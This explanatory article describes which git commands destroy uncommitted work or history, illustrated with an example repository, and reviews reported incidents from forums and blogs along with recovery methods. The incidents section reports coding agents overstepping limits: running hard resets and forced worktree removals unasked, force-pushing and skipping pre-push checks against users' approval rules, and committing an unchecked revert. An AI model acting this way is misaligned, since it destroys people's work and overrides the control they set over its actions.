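# Coding agents' git commands that destroy uncommitted work and version history

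## What does git keep, and what do its destructive commands discard?

Git is a version control system, a program that records successive states of a project's files so that people can compare them, go back to an earlier one and combine work they did in parallel. Software developers use it almost everywhere, and coding agents now use it too. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a software project over many steps. The model produces only text, so a program around it, called the harness, picks out the commands, runs them and applies the permissions the user has set. Well-known harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor.

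Some destructive git commands delete uncommitted edits, which aren't yet saved in the project's history, and others remove commits from the branch where people expect to find them. All of these commands have legitimate uses, and programmers ran them by mistake long before there were agents. But an agent often works in the same folder as a person, so the lost edits may be the person's. How much is lost depends on the command, its flags, and whether the person had staged or committed the work.

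### How git holds a project's files

The working tree is the set of project files currently on disk. Atlassian's beginner tutorial *git reset* introduces it as the first of several "trees" that git's commands act on. Editors, compilers and agents change these files directly, and git does not save a copy when they do.

A commit is a saved snapshot of the project that also records its parent snapshots. `git add` copies the current contents of chosen files into the staging area (usually called the index in the manual), which holds the file contents for the next commit. `git commit` then saves those contents as a snapshot. Up to three versions of a file can therefore exist at once: one in the last commit, one in the staging area and one on disk. Most confusion about destructive commands comes from losing track of which version a command reads and which it overwrites.

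A branch is a movable name that points to one commit, and through it to that commit's history. HEAD points to the branch or commit now checked out, whose files fill the working tree. The diagrams in Git's manual page for `git checkout` show that when a user commits on a branch, git creates a new snapshot with the old commit as its parent, then moves the branch name forward to the new commit. HEAD still points to the branch. A branch name can also move backwards. The commits it leaves behind are not deleted at once, but no branch leads to them any more. For some weeks, they can still be found through the reflog, a local record of the commits that HEAD and each branch have pointed to.

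A remote is another copy of the repository, usually on a server. People send commits to it with `git push` and collect commits from it with `git fetch` or `git pull`. These commands transfer only commits, so uncommitted changes in the staging area or the working tree exist on one machine.

An untracked file is in the project folder but in neither the last commit nor the staging area, as is the case for a newly created file. An ignored file is an untracked file whose name matches a pattern in a list, normally a file called `.gitignore`, which keeps it out of git's reports and stops people from adding it by accident. People use this list for output that a machine can regenerate in a minute, such as compiled programs, but also for private settings such as passwords, which nobody wants in a shared history and no machine can regenerate.

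### A repository with five pieces of work

Suppose a programmer, Ines, maintains a small program that prints tide tables. The branch `main` agrees with the remote. She has started a second branch, `harbours`, and is in the middle of an afternoon's work on it. At this moment her folder holds five pieces of work:

- an unpushed commit on `harbours`, which adds three harbours to `harbours.csv`;
- a staged edit to `tides.py`, which corrects a rounding error;
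- an unstaged edit to `README.md`, a new paragraph of instructions;
- a new untracked file, `test_tides.py`;
- an ignored file, `settings.env`, with her password for the service that supplies the tide data.

The history looks like this, with A and B on the server and C only on her machine:

```
A --- B           main
       \
        C         harbours   (HEAD points here)
```

The command `git status --short --ignored` prints the state of the files:

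```
 M README.md
M  tides.py
?? test_tides.py
!! settings.env
```

An M in the first column marks a staged change, and an M in the second marks an unstaged one. `??` marks the untracked file, and `!!` marks the ignored file, which appears only because of the `--ignored` flag. Commit C is missing because the short format lists only files unless the user adds `--branch`. Plain `git status`, which prints a longer report, does count unpushed commits, but only on a branch linked to one on the server, and Ines has not linked hers yet. An agent that runs plain `git status` before tidying up therefore sees only three of the five pieces.

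### Resetting

`git reset --hard` makes the staging area and the tracked files on disk match a commit, by default the one that `HEAD` points to. In this repository, it removes the rounding fix and the new paragraph but leaves the other three pieces alone. Given an earlier commit, it also moves the branch to that commit. For example, `git reset --hard HEAD~1` resets to the parent of the current commit. This moves the branch `harbours` to B and removes the three harbours from `harbours.csv`. It also removes both edits, although they were unrelated to the commit that Ines or her agent wanted to undo.

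The command's output doesn't show that uncommitted work was lost. A blog post, adamj.eu's *Git*, demonstrates this in a repository of jigsaw pictures, where the last commit concerns a cloud and an uncommitted edit concerns a rainbow. The reset prints a single line with HEAD's new position. The rainbow edit is gone, and `git status` reports a clean working tree. The post calls the command as destructive as a git command can be, because git can recover committed work but not uncommitted work. That is true of the paragraph in `README.md` but a little too strong for staged edits, because `git add` has already written a copy of their contents into the repository.

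A hard reset mostly leaves untracked files alone, except those in the way of files git has to write. Git's current manual page for reset says only that it "may overwrite untracked files"; an older edition said more exactly that untracked files or directories in the way of tracked ones are "simply deleted". Suppose a colleague has pushed his own `test_tides.py` to `main`. Ines's agent fetches it and runs `git reset --hard origin/main`, a common way to make a local branch match the server (`origin/main` is the local record of where the server's `main` is). The colleague's file overwrites hers, which git can't restore because it never had a copy.

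Although `git reset --hard` leaves new untracked files in place, it can delete a new file that has been staged. If Ines runs `git add test_tides.py` just before the reset, the file counts as tracked, and a hard reset deletes tracked files from disk if the target commit does not contain them.

`git reset --keep` is the milder way to drop a commit. As before, `git reset --keep HEAD~1` moves `harbours` to B and removes the three harbours from `harbours.csv`, but it keeps the paragraph in `README.md` and the rounding fix in `tides.py`. The fix is no longer staged. According to the tables at the end of Git's page, `--keep` leaves staged edits on disk but unstages them. If commit C had also changed `README.md`, the command would stop with an error and change nothing, because git could not undo the commit's change to the file without disturbing Ines's paragraph.

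Two other modes discard even less. `git reset --soft HEAD~1` moves the branch name but leaves the files and staging area unchanged, so the three harbours become a staged change. The default mode, `--mixed`, moves the branch name and clears staged changes from the staging area, but leaves every file on disk as it was. With either mode, Ines loses the commit from the branch's history but keeps all her text, unless she had staged one version of `tides.py` and then edited it further before running `--mixed`. In that case, the staged version would drop out of the staging area and only the later one would remain.

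`git reset --merge` keeps unstaged edits but discards staged ones, as the tables show. It is meant for backing out of a merge, the operation that combines two branches. Git's manual recommends it over `--hard` for someone who has pulled a colleague's work into a folder with local edits and regrets it. In that situation it keeps the local edits. It discards staged changes because a merge in progress writes its results into the staging area, and the user wants to remove those results. Outside a merge, it discards the user's own staged work. Run in Ines's repository with `HEAD~1`, it keeps the unstaged paragraph in `README.md` and discards the staged fix in `tides.py`.

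None of the milder modes of `git reset` discards edits for someone who wants them gone. `git reset --keep` with no commit named only unstages them. That user can save the edits somewhere first. For commits, the manual's recipe is to create a second branch at the current position before moving the first one back. Ines could run `git branch harbours-later` and then reset `harbours` to B, and the commit would stay on a branch throughout. The manual's example uses `--hard` for the reset, which would still discard uncommitted edits; using `--keep` instead would preserve them.

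### Copying an old version over a modified file

`git checkout` switches to a branch if given a branch name, and replaces a file if given a file name. In Ines's repository, `git checkout harbours` is harmless, but `git checkout harbours.csv` would discard any unstaged edits to that file. Git treats an ambiguous name as a branch or commit unless a double dash precedes it, as in `git checkout -- README.md`, which makes git treat the name as a file. A later command, `git restore`, replaces files but doesn't switch branches.

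Both `git checkout -- README.md` and `git restore README.md` delete the new paragraph without asking for confirmation or showing what was in it. According to Git's manual page for restore, the replacement comes from the staging area by default, not the last commit. Ines has staged nothing in `README.md`, so its staged version matches the last commit and the paragraph is lost. For `tides.py`, the staging area already holds the rounding fix, so `git restore tides.py` changes nothing. If she had added a comment to the file after staging it, the command would delete the comment and keep the fix. Running `git restore .`, which covers every tracked file in the current directory, therefore removes only one of her five pieces of work.

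When a `git checkout` command names a commit, it overwrites staged edits too. `git checkout HEAD -- tides.py` copies the version in the last commit into both the staging area and the working tree, so the fix is gone from both. `git restore --source=HEAD --staged --worktree tides.py` does the same, and the manual gives `git restore -s@ -SW` as a short form. A person or filter looking for dangerous commands has to distinguish `git checkout -- .` from `git checkout HEAD -- .`, because only the second discards staged edits.

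The two commands also differ in whether they delete files. By default, `git checkout` never deletes a file when it copies from a commit, whereas `git restore` removes a tracked file that does not exist in the source, also according to a newer edition of Git's page. If commit C had added a new file, `git restore --source=main .` would delete it from disk, and `git checkout main -- .` would leave it in place. In either case, commit C would still hold a copy, but without any edits made since.

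The milder form, `git restore --staged tides.py`, copies the last commit's version into the staging area and leaves the working tree alone, so the rounding fix stays on disk as an unstaged edit. It is the right command when a change was staged by mistake. But afterward, `git restore tides.py`, which did nothing while the fix was staged, deletes the fix. Running the two commands in sequence is natural, and git's own hints suggest both steps. In the sample output in Git's *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of the handbook on the project's website, `git status` lists the command for unstaging a file and then, under the next heading, the command for discarding changes in the working directory. Adding `-p` to either checkout or restore makes git show the changes one by one, so the user can choose which to discard.

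### Switching branches by force

An ordinary branch switch is one of git's safer operations. If Ines runs `git checkout main`, git keeps her edits to `tides.py` and `README.md` because the two branches differ only in `harbours.csv`. If the branches differed in a file she had edited, the command would fail with an error and change nothing.

`git checkout -f main` switches branches regardless and discards both of Ines's edits, staged and unstaged. According to Git's manual, it also deletes any untracked files or directories that are in the way. For `git switch`, a newer command that only changes branches, `-f` is documented as an alias of `--discard-changes`, which makes both the staging area and the working tree match the target. Commit C stays on `harbours`, and Ines gets it back when she returns to that branch. She didn't need to force the switch, since a plain one would have worked and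 carried both edits over to `main`.

Ignored files have less protection than untracked ones when git switches branches. Git silently overwrites an ignored file if the new branch contains a file of the same name, even without `-f`. If someone committed a `settings.env` to `main` by mistake, as people sometimes do, an ordinary `git checkout main` would overwrite Ines's copy and she would lose her password. The option `--no-overwrite-ignore` makes the command stop instead.

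When a plain switch fails because C also changed `README.md`, `git checkout -m` is a milder alternative to forcing it. According to the manual for git 2.55 (June 2026), `-m` sets the local changes aside, switches, and reapplies them on the new branch. If they conflict, git saves them in the stash list (a store of set-aside edits) and prints a message suggesting that the user either resolve the conflict now or run `git reset --hard` and apply the saved changes later. The reset is safe here because the edits are already in the stash list, but the same command deletes uncommitted edits that haven't been saved.

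### Cleaning

The commands so far affect files that git tracks. `git clean` deletes untracked files, and it is the only command here whose whole purpose is to delete files of which git has no copy. In the default configuration, it deletes nothing unless the user adds `-f` (force). With `-f` alone, it deletes untracked files but skips untracked directories; adding `-d` includes those directories. So `git clean -fd` deletes `test_tides.py`, and would have done so even if Ines had put it in a new `tests` folder. Her commit and two edits remain, as does `settings.env`, because `git clean` skips ignored files by default.

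The flag `-x` removes that exemption, so `git clean -fdx` deletes both `test_tides.py` and `settings.env`. Git's manual page presents `-x` as a way to remove build products and, combined with a reset or restore, to get a pristine directory for a test build. This is accurate and useful when a folder's ignored files are all compiler output. The page also describes `-X`, with a capital letter, which removes only the ignored files, as a way to rebuild from scratch while keeping "manually created files". But `-X` would delete `settings.env`, which Ines typed by hand. The manual's description is accurate only if all ignored files are machine-generated, and they can also include passwords, local databases and private notes.

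A dry run lists what `git clean` would delete without deleting it. `git clean -nd` prints `Would remove test_tides.py`, and `git clean -ndx` prints a second line for `settings.env`. The other flags have to match those of the real command, because somebody who checks with `-nd` and then runs `-fdx` deletes `settings.env` without having seen it listed. Git's handbook recommends that anyone unsure of the outcome run `-n` first, and warns that there is often no way to retrieve the contents afterwards. The dry run shows only the files' names, not whether anybody wants them, so a reader who did not write `test_tides.py` may take it for debris.

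Two other options let the user keep particular files. `-i` makes the command interactive, and the user can then decide on files one at a time. `-e` excludes files that match a pattern, even when combined with `-x`, so `git clean -fdx -e settings.env` deletes the build output but keeps the password in `settings.env`. The command also starts from the current directory, which limits the damage when someone runs it in a subfolder. It skips any git repository nested inside an untracked folder unless `-f` is given twice.

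Whether a clean or a hard reset deletes `test_tides.py` depends on whether Ines has run `git add` on it. A clean deletes the file only before she adds it, and a hard reset only after. People who want a fresh folder run both, which deletes the file either way. If they run the clean with `-x`, only committed files remain.

### Stashing, and dropping the stash

`git stash` is meant to keep unfinished work safe while the user does something else. It saves modified tracked files and staged changes on a stack, then returns those files on disk to their state in the last commit. In Ines's repository, the command saves the rounding fix and the paragraph but leaves `test_tides.py` and `settings.env` in the folder, because a plain stash includes neither untracked nor ignored files.

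The second command, `git stash drop`, deletes an entry from the stack, by default the newest, and the two edits with it. Together, the two commands have the same effect on the five pieces as `git reset --hard`, though neither looks alarming on its own. According to git's manual page for stash, git's normal safety mechanisms do not recover a dropped entry. `git stash clear` deletes every entry at once, and according to the same page, these may also be impossible to recover.

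The more a stash includes, the more work is lost when it is dropped. With `-u`, the stash also includes `test_tides.py`, so dropping it removes three pieces of work. With `--all`, it includes `settings.env` too, and dropping it removes four. Git's handbook suggests `git stash --all` as the safer alternative to `git clean`, since it empties the folder just as thoroughly but keeps the contents in the stash until the drop. The tide program has no password, though, until somebody restores `settings.env`.

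`git stash apply` restores the stashed edits and keeps the entry on the stack, while `git stash pop` restores them and then drops the entry. With `apply --index`, the rounding fix returns as a staged edit; without `--index`, both edits come back unstaged. The newest entry is always `stash@{0}`, and each new stash raises the older entries' numbers by one, so an agent that shares the stack should check that `stash@{0}` is its own entry before dropping it. When the folder has no changes to save, `git stash` creates no entry, and a drop that follows removes whatever Ines stashed last week.

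### Deleting a branch

A branch is only a name, and `git branch -D harbours` deletes that name. Git does not allow this while `harbours` is the current branch, so an agent would switch to `main` first. The plain switch carries Ines's edits along, so all four pieces of her uncommitted work are still there after the deletion. Commit C also remains in the repository, but no branch leads to it, and `harbours.csv` on disk no longer has the three new harbours. According to Git's manual page, the deletion also removes the branch's own reflog, which leaves HEAD's reflog as the only local record of where the branch stood.

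The milder form, `git branch -d harbours`, uses a lowercase `d` and deletes the branch only if its commits are already in its upstream branch (the server branch the user has linked it to) or, if it has no upstream, in the history of HEAD. Commit C is in neither, so git stops with an error. Once someone merges `harbours` into `main`, the same command succeeds and loses nothing.

Two less obvious operations can also leave commits that no branch includes. The first is `git checkout -B harbours main`. With a lowercase `-b`, the command would fail because `harbours` already exists, but `-B` moves the existing branch to `main`, so it no longer includes C. The second needs no forceful flag. If HEAD points directly to a commit and not to a branch (a detached HEAD, which results from checking out an old version by its number), new commits are reachable only from HEAD. The manual for checkout gives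 an example in which a user makes two such commits and then runs a plain `git checkout master`, after which only the reflog refers to them. Git's routine clean-up eventually deletes them unless someone gives them a name.

### Rewriting history and pushing by force

Rewriting history means replacing a branch's commits or removing some of them from the branch. `git reset` to an earlier commit removes the later commits from the branch, `git commit --amend` replaces the last commit, and `git rebase` copies a series of commits onto a new starting point. These changes affect nobody else while the commits exist on only one machine, but Git's manual warns users not to drop commits this way after sharing them.

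An ordinary push can only add to a remote branch's history, and it fails if it would have to remove anything. A force-push replaces that history with the local version, removing from the remote branch any commits the local version lacks, including any made by colleagues.

### Which command removes which piece

The table shows what each command does to Ines's repository in its starting state, with commit C on `harbours` and HEAD on that branch. "Off the branch" means the branch no longer includes the commit, though the repository still keeps it for a time. An asterisk marks files that the command would also destroy if the target commit contained a file of the same name.

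| Command | Unpushed commit | Staged edit | Unstaged edit | Untracked file | Ignored file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | stays | removed | removed | stays | stays |
| `git reset --hard HEAD~1` | off the branch | removed | removed | stays* | stays* |
| `git reset --merge HEAD~1` | off the branch | removed | stays | stays | stays |
| `git reset --keep HEAD~1` | off the branch | stays, unstaged | stays | stays | stays |
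| `git restore .` or `git checkout -- .` | stays | stays | removed | stays | stays |
| `git checkout HEAD -- .` | stays | removed | removed | stays | stays |
| `git restore --staged .` | stays | stays, unstaged | stays | stays | stays |
| `git checkout -f main` | stays on `harbours` | removed | removed | stays* | stays* |
| `git clean -fd` | stays | stays | stays | removed | stays |
| `git clean -fdx` | stays | stays | stays | removed | removed |
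| `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | stays | removed | removed | stays | stays |
| `git stash --all`, then `git stash drop` | stays | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| `git checkout main`, then `git branch -D harbours` | on no branch | stays | stays | stays | stays* |

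## What has happened in the reported cases?

Most public reports of agents destroying work come from Cursor's user forum, the issue trackers of Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent for the terminal), and developers' blogs. The table above includes most of the commands in these reports. Users had usually asked for something small, such as leaving a file out of a commit or tidying up a folder.

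### Edits lost on one machine

In an early thread, *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user of Cursor 0.48.8 asked for the right syntax to solve a colleague's git problem. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the `git fetch` command that the colleague needed. It then ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the user's own project and removed hours of uncommitted work. The user had turned on auto-run, which lets the agent run commands without approval. The user later remembered that the editor keeps a history of each file outside git, and recovered everything from it in half an hour. One reply in the thread called the loss user error because nobody should turn auto-run on.

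*Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox* describes a later case, in which a Cursor user showed the agent the output of `git status` and told it not to commit some of the files. One of them was `Biblio/ref.bib`, which held several new bibliography entries. The agent ran `git restore Biblio/ref.bib`. This kept the entries out of the commit but also deleted them from the file, and neither git nor Cursor's own history had a copy. A Cursor employee confirmed from the user's screenshot of the command that the agent had removed the changes, called this "a known issue", and suggested turning off auto-run or committing before any git task.

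Another participant in that thread doubted that this was a bug, since the command had run successfully. Git did behave as documented, but the agent could have followed the instruction by leaving the file unstaged.

*Composer 2 deleted pending changes* describes a request that went wrong in May 2026. A user with about twenty changed files asked Composer 2, one of Cursor's own models, to make a pull request (a proposal to merge a branch, which others can review first) from only the interface changes. The pull request was fine, but the other changes, about three quarters of the progress made in that conversation, had disappeared. When the user asked whether the wording of the request was to blame, Cursor replied "no, this isn't on you" and said the model should have stashed the other changes or made a backup branch. The thread doesn't show which command the agent ran. If the agent stashed the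 changes and never restored them, they were still in the stash list when the user gave up on them and built something else.

Agents also overwrite people's edits while undoing their own. *Bug Report* (18 November 2025) concerns Composer-1, an earlier Cursor model. The user asked for a flag to switch off commits to GitHub, and had repeatedly told the agent to explain every change and get permission first. The agent edited several files anyway. To undo its edits, it ran `git checkout HEAD --` on those files, which returned them to the last commit and removed any other uncommitted changes in them. The report is vague about what was lost, and in one place mentions only "potentially uncommitted work". Cursor's staff escalated the report and asked for the session's request IDs. *Cursor use Git to revert your work w/o confirmation* describes a more definite loss. With auto-run on, the agent reverted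 a branch and wiped out work that the user had done in a different editor, Visual Studio.

The loss can also happen on a remote machine that the user isn't watching. *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* (Kunze, 2026) describes a user with little knowledge of git who asked the agent to "git and sync" a PC with a remote machine. A push had failed because the remote machine refused updates while its working tree had uncommitted changes. The agent logged in to the remote machine, ran `git stash push -u`, and then pushed successfully. The command stashed the uncommitted changes and removed untracked files that weren't ignored from the remote machine's disk, including the application's credential files. Kunze's report calls the files deleted, but Cursor's staff pointed out that the stash should still contain them, gave the commands for recovering them, and described the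 agents' handling of such commands as a known concern.

When several agents share a folder, they can destroy work before anyone runs git. In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens* (2026), Prejsnar describes asking Cursor to restructure a Java program and not to stop until it had finished every item on a list. The working tree already held a lot of uncommitted work. The main agent started several subagents, each doing part of the job, and they overwrote each other's edits in that shared tree. Attempts to repair the damage reportedly used `git reset --hard` and a clean-up similar to `git clean`. These removed earlier feature work and the project's policy files for AI tools, which nobody had ever committed. The agent then started writing the lost code again without asking how to recover it. A Cursor employee blamed auto-run and the shared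 working tree, and told Prejsnar that Cursor was at fault. The thread makes the loss clear but doesn't reproduce the commands, and the employee's reply takes them from Prejsnar's account.

*The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees* (Gaubert, 2026) gives the fullest account of a loss with Claude Code. Gaubert had about thirty linked worktrees, which are additional working trees attached to the same repository, usually each on its own branch. Several contained unfinished work. He asked the agent to remove a single stale worktree whose folder no longer existed. The agent removed it with `git worktree remove --force`, then offered to clean up the ones he no longer needed. He told it to go ahead, expecting a list. The agent instead ran the same command in a loop over every worktree and deleted all 29 active ones within thirty seconds.

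Without `--force`, git refuses to remove a worktree that has uncommitted changes, so the flag disabled the one check that would have caught the mistake. The agent then reassured Gaubert that the branches still existed. They did, and they held his last commits, but his uncommitted work had been in the deleted folders. Claude Code had shown him the commands for approval, and he admits that after weeks of good results he was approving them without reading them. He mentions no reply from Anthropic in his post. Anthropic later made Claude Code's auto mode block several destructive git commands.

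Other reports about Claude Code come mainly from secondhand summaries. yurukusa's *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* covers three issues filed between 25 April and 8 May 2026 by unconnected users on Windows and macOS, all of whom had lost uncommitted work. A StudioMeyer lesson on undoing changes safely says that a user named Jeff Kelling lost hours of work to `git reset --hard` in January 2026 and that Anthropic acknowledged the report. cc-safe-setup's *Prevent Claude Code git reset --hard Disasters* mentions a user who lost manual edits to more than thirty files through `git checkout` or `git restore`. These accounts are consistent with the better-documented ones, but they are weaker evidence because yurukusa also publishes cc-safe-setup, a package of scripts that block such commands, and because short summaries omit the details needed to check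 the cause.

### Pushes that changed a branch on the server

In August 2026, a developer described on the blog of the software company Karakun (2026) how Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, emptied the main branches of two repositories without a force-push. During routine maintenance, the agent wrote a script to tidy a configuration file and a test that imported the script. Importing the script ran it, so the test cloned both repositories, wrote broken configuration to them, committed it and pushed it to `main`.

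The agent noticed a failing build and tried to undo the bad commits with `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses an old one. It was working in a shallow clone, a copy that contains only the latest commit. Git works out what a commit changed by comparing it with its parent. Because the parent was missing, git treated the commit as having created every file in the project, so the revert deleted them all. The agent had used `--no-commit`, which leaves the result in the staging area for inspection, but it committed and pushed the result without inspecting it. That removed 151 files from one branch and 723 from the other.

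The developer learned all this from the agent's account, after it had restored both branches from full clones. Nothing was permanently lost, because the ordinary pushes had left the earlier snapshots in the history. One of the empty versions triggered a deployment of the live website, but the build failed and the old site stayed up, which the developer calls "pure luck". Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks each command before it runs, had allowed all the commands, each of which looked ordinary by itself.

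Two weeks later, in another repository, the same developer's agent force-pushed an amended commit. It first tried `git push --force-with-lease`, which fails if the remote branch has changed since the local repository last recorded its position. The push failed for that reason, so the agent immediately retried with plain `--force`, which skips the check, and replaced only its own commit.

In other first-hand reports, agents also force-pushed without the user's approval. zeroasterisk reported in *should always require user confirmation before git push --force* (August 2025) that Gemini CLI had committed and pushed a change to `main`. When the user pointed out a bug in the change, the agent fixed it, amended the commit and force-pushed without asking. zeroasterisk warns that the push could have removed other people's commits but doesn't claim that it did. The issue is labelled as an important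 bug but has no reply from Google. xinbenlv described a similar event with Cursor in *Tell HN* in January 2026. The user's rules required approval for every git operation, but after resolving a conflict as asked, the agent ran `git push --force-with-lease --no-verify`. The second flag skips any checks the user has set to run before a push. When challenged, the agent replied that a force-push is normal after a rebase. That is correct, since a rebase replaces commits that the server may already have, but xinbenlv wanted to decide whether to force-push.

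There is good first-hand evidence that agents force-push to `main` without being asked, but claims that this destroyed other people's commits are much harder to trust and remain unverified. In *Concurrent autoiter sessions force-pushed each other*, 孫 says that one agent session overwrote another's commits on `main`, losing four files and thirty minutes of work. According to the post, both sessions ran a plain `git push`, and the later one overwrote the earlier one's work because it had fetched before the earlier one pushed. But git rejects a plain push in that situation, so either a session used a force flag that the post doesn't mention or the files disappeared in some other way. *Prevent Claude Code Force-Push to Main* describes a team that found its history rewritten after a session at three in the morning, and uses the story to promote a blocking script. Authensor's *AI Agent Rewrote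 Git History with Force Push* says an agent overwrote three days of commits by four people, but it gives no name or repository to check, and the page advertises a product that prevents such overwrites.

### Did the model run the command?

A folder that has lost its edits looks the same whatever caused the loss. The model may have chosen the command as a step in its task, as in most of the cases above. The harness may have run git by itself because of a bug in its code. The command may also have come from other automation on the machine, such as a script that syncs a folder with a server.

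In March 2026 a widely read report blamed Claude Code for resets that another program had made. The Hacker News post *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026) linked to issue 40710 on Claude Code's tracker, where a user reported that the program was hard-resetting their repository every ten minutes. About three hours later a commenter named Jarred replied that Claude Code had no code that runs this command, and guessed that the user had set up a recurring prompt or a scheduled task. The user eventually traced the resets instead to a tool of their own, which was running on the same machine for testing. When its settings pointed at a local folder, the tool reset that folder to match the server each time it checked for updates. The user posted the correction and withdrew the claim.

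*Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD* (Razumovskiy, 2026) describes an incident from the day before that claim appeared. Two and a half hours into a session with Cursor, the uncommitted changes in 45 files disappeared from the working folder, though they survived in the stash. The agent was only reading code when this happened, and it kept working without the changes. Razumovskiy suspected Cursor's checkpoints, which are copies of file contents that a harness saves so that its edits can be undone. A Cursor employee answered that checkpoints are separate from git and use neither command, and thought a bug had made "an internal workspace operation" of the editor run git without asking. The thread ends before anyone found the exact trigger, so this diagnosis is provisional. It is still fairly credible, because Cursor was accepting blame and the evidence is unusually detailed.

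That evidence came from several records, each with gaps. The session record lists the commands that the model passed to the harness. Razumovskiy's session record showed no terminal commands or file edits in the 34 seconds around the loss, which is evidence that the model didn't cause it. In the bibliography case, a screenshot of the session shows the agent running `git restore`. But a missing command doesn't always rule out the model. At Karakun, the first pushes happened inside a script, so searching the agent's commands for `git push` would not have found them. Such a search would also miss a scheduled task that an agent had set up earlier.

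The reflog can show when a git command ran. Razumovskiy's has the entry `reset: moving to HEAD` at 22:05:11, one second after the stash's timestamp, and no other git operation in the seven hours before that. `git stash` leaves such an entry even without a separate `git reset`, because it finishes by resetting the folder. The reflog doesn't name the program that called git, and it doesn't record `git clean` or `git restore` on a file, since neither moves HEAD. It would not have helped the user who lost the bibliography entries.

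A list of running processes can show which program is responsible, if someone checks at the right moment. The user who filed issue 40710 checked every tenth of a second and found no git process around the resets. A commenter pointed out that git commands often finish faster than that, and suggested replacing git with a small program that logs every call before passing it on. This would still miss tools that have git's functions built in and never call the `git` command.

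Tracing file writes can identify the process responsible. In *Cursor keeps re-writing many files in my project for no apparent reason*, a user did this and found Cursor's main process rewriting about a hundred files every five minutes, even with no tabs open. That suggests that the harness was responsible, though the thread only guesses at the reason. A simpler test for recurring changes, which another commenter recommended for the ten-minute resets, is to close the agent and see whether they continue.

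In some cases, there is too little evidence to establish the cause. In *Cursor deleted my project all scripts without any alert*, a user of Cursor 0.49.6 asked the agent to push a project to GitHub. The push failed, the agent force-pushed to `main`, and the user then saw no files on GitHub. Two oddly named copies of the project's folders appeared on disk. The user clicked the editor's revert button, dismissed or accepted a dialog they only partly remembered, and found that older files were now missing too. A bad command by the model, a fault in the revert function, or both in succession could explain this, and nobody from Cursor replied to the post.

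Another problem with several of these reports is that an agent helped write them. Razumovskiy had Cursor collect the logs and answer the staff's questions. Kunze's report identifies the session by the most recently changed transcript file, but acknowledges that this "may be this conversation", the one in which the report was being written. The logs are still real, but an explanation written by the agent under suspicion needs to be checked against them.

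### Why the reports give no rate

The withdrawn claim also shows why counting reports is misleading, since a tally of posts would count one user's misconfigured tool three times. On 30 March, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) presented the ten-minute resets as an established behaviour of Claude Code. *Claude Code just git reset --hard my repo*, by austin, went further, opening with "It happened to me too" and a loss of two hours' work. The work may have been lost to another command, but the mechanism described in the post didn't exist.

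The reports can't be used to calculate a rate, even if they are accurate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Users who recover their work in a few minutes may never post, and some who lose a new file may never notice. Counting posts also gives the same weight to *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, about a project its user had been building for almost a year, and a reset that another user repaired in half an hour. When Cursor's staff call something a known issue, they confirm that it has happened to more than one person, but they give no number.

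The forum posts can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, however many accumulate, because that requires a set of sessions that includes those in which nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang et al., 2026) used such a set, analysing 20,574 real sessions for several kinds of misbehaviour, including ignoring explicit instructions and rewriting files that nobody had asked the agents to touch.

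## What can be recovered afterwards, and how?

Some users in these reports got everything back, while others may have given up on work that was still in the repository. Suppose an agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~1` and then `git clean -fdx` in Ines's repository to get a clean folder for a test. All five pieces of her work disappear from view. Git can restore the commit exactly, and probably the staged rounding fix too. It has no copy of the new paragraph in `README.md`, the test file or the password file, so Ines would have to recover those from somewhere else.

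### Before restoring anything

Ines should first stop the agent, along with any scheduled task or sync program that works in the folder. An agent that notices its mistake may try to repair it and make things worse, as reportedly happened in Prejsnar's case. She should leave the terminal and the editor open, because the terminal may still show the identifiers of lost commits and the editor's undo history may still contain old text.

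Next she copies the whole folder, including the hidden `.git` folder where git keeps its data:

```
$ cp -a tides tides-spare
```

A `git clone` can't replace a full copy of the repository directory, because it leaves out the original's reflog and uncommitted files. In a linked worktree, `.git` is a file that points to the main repository, so the user would have to copy the main repository as well. The user then leaves the copy untouched and works in the original, where `git config maintenance.auto false` stops git from cleaning up automatically.

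Before changing anything else, she looks at what is left:

```
$ git status --ignored
$ git stash list
$ git reflog
```

The stash list is worth checking early, since the credential files that Kunze reported as deleted should still have been in a stash. She restores whatever she finds onto a new branch. Creating a branch only adds a name, so a wrong guess does no harm.

### The lost commit

The reset moved `harbours` back to B, but commit C is still in the repository and the reflog still lists it:

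```
$ git reflog
b82d4e1 HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to HEAD~1
c5e91ab HEAD@{1}: commit: Add three harbours
b82d4e1 HEAD@{2}: checkout: moving from main to harbours
```

The newest entry is at the top. Each line begins with a shortened hash, the number by which git identifies a commit. The first line is the agent's reset, and the second shows that HEAD was at `c5e91ab` before it. Ines gives that commit a name again:

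```
$ git branch rescue c5e91ab
$ git log --oneline rescue
c5e91ab Add three harbours
b82d4e1 Read tide data from the new service
a13f0c7 First version
```

Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, another chapter of the handbook, shows how to recover two commits in the same way. It also recommends `git log -g`, which prints the reflog with dates and authors and so helps tell similar entries apart. Once Ines has checked the rescue branch, she can run `git merge --ff-only rescue` on `harbours` to move `harbours` forward to C.

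jpaul.me's *Your AI Just Force-Pushed Over a Day of Work. Now What?* gives `git reset --hard c5e91ab` as a shorter alternative to making a branch. This recovers the commit, but it is the same command that caused the loss. If the agent had dropped the commit with `git reset --keep`, Ines's two edits would still be on disk, and recovering the commit with `git reset --hard` would delete them.

Git also saves the previous position under the name `ORIG_HEAD`, so `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD` would have worked without a search. Blain's *revisions.txt*, a clarification of git's manual, lists four commands that write `ORIG_HEAD`, namely `git am` (which applies patches sent by email), `git merge`, `git rebase` and `git reset`. Each overwrites the previous value, so a second reset by the agent would have made `ORIG_HEAD` useless here. The value can also be overwritten during a rebase, and for that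 case Blain points to the branch's own reflog, where `harbours@{1}` is the position before the branch last moved.

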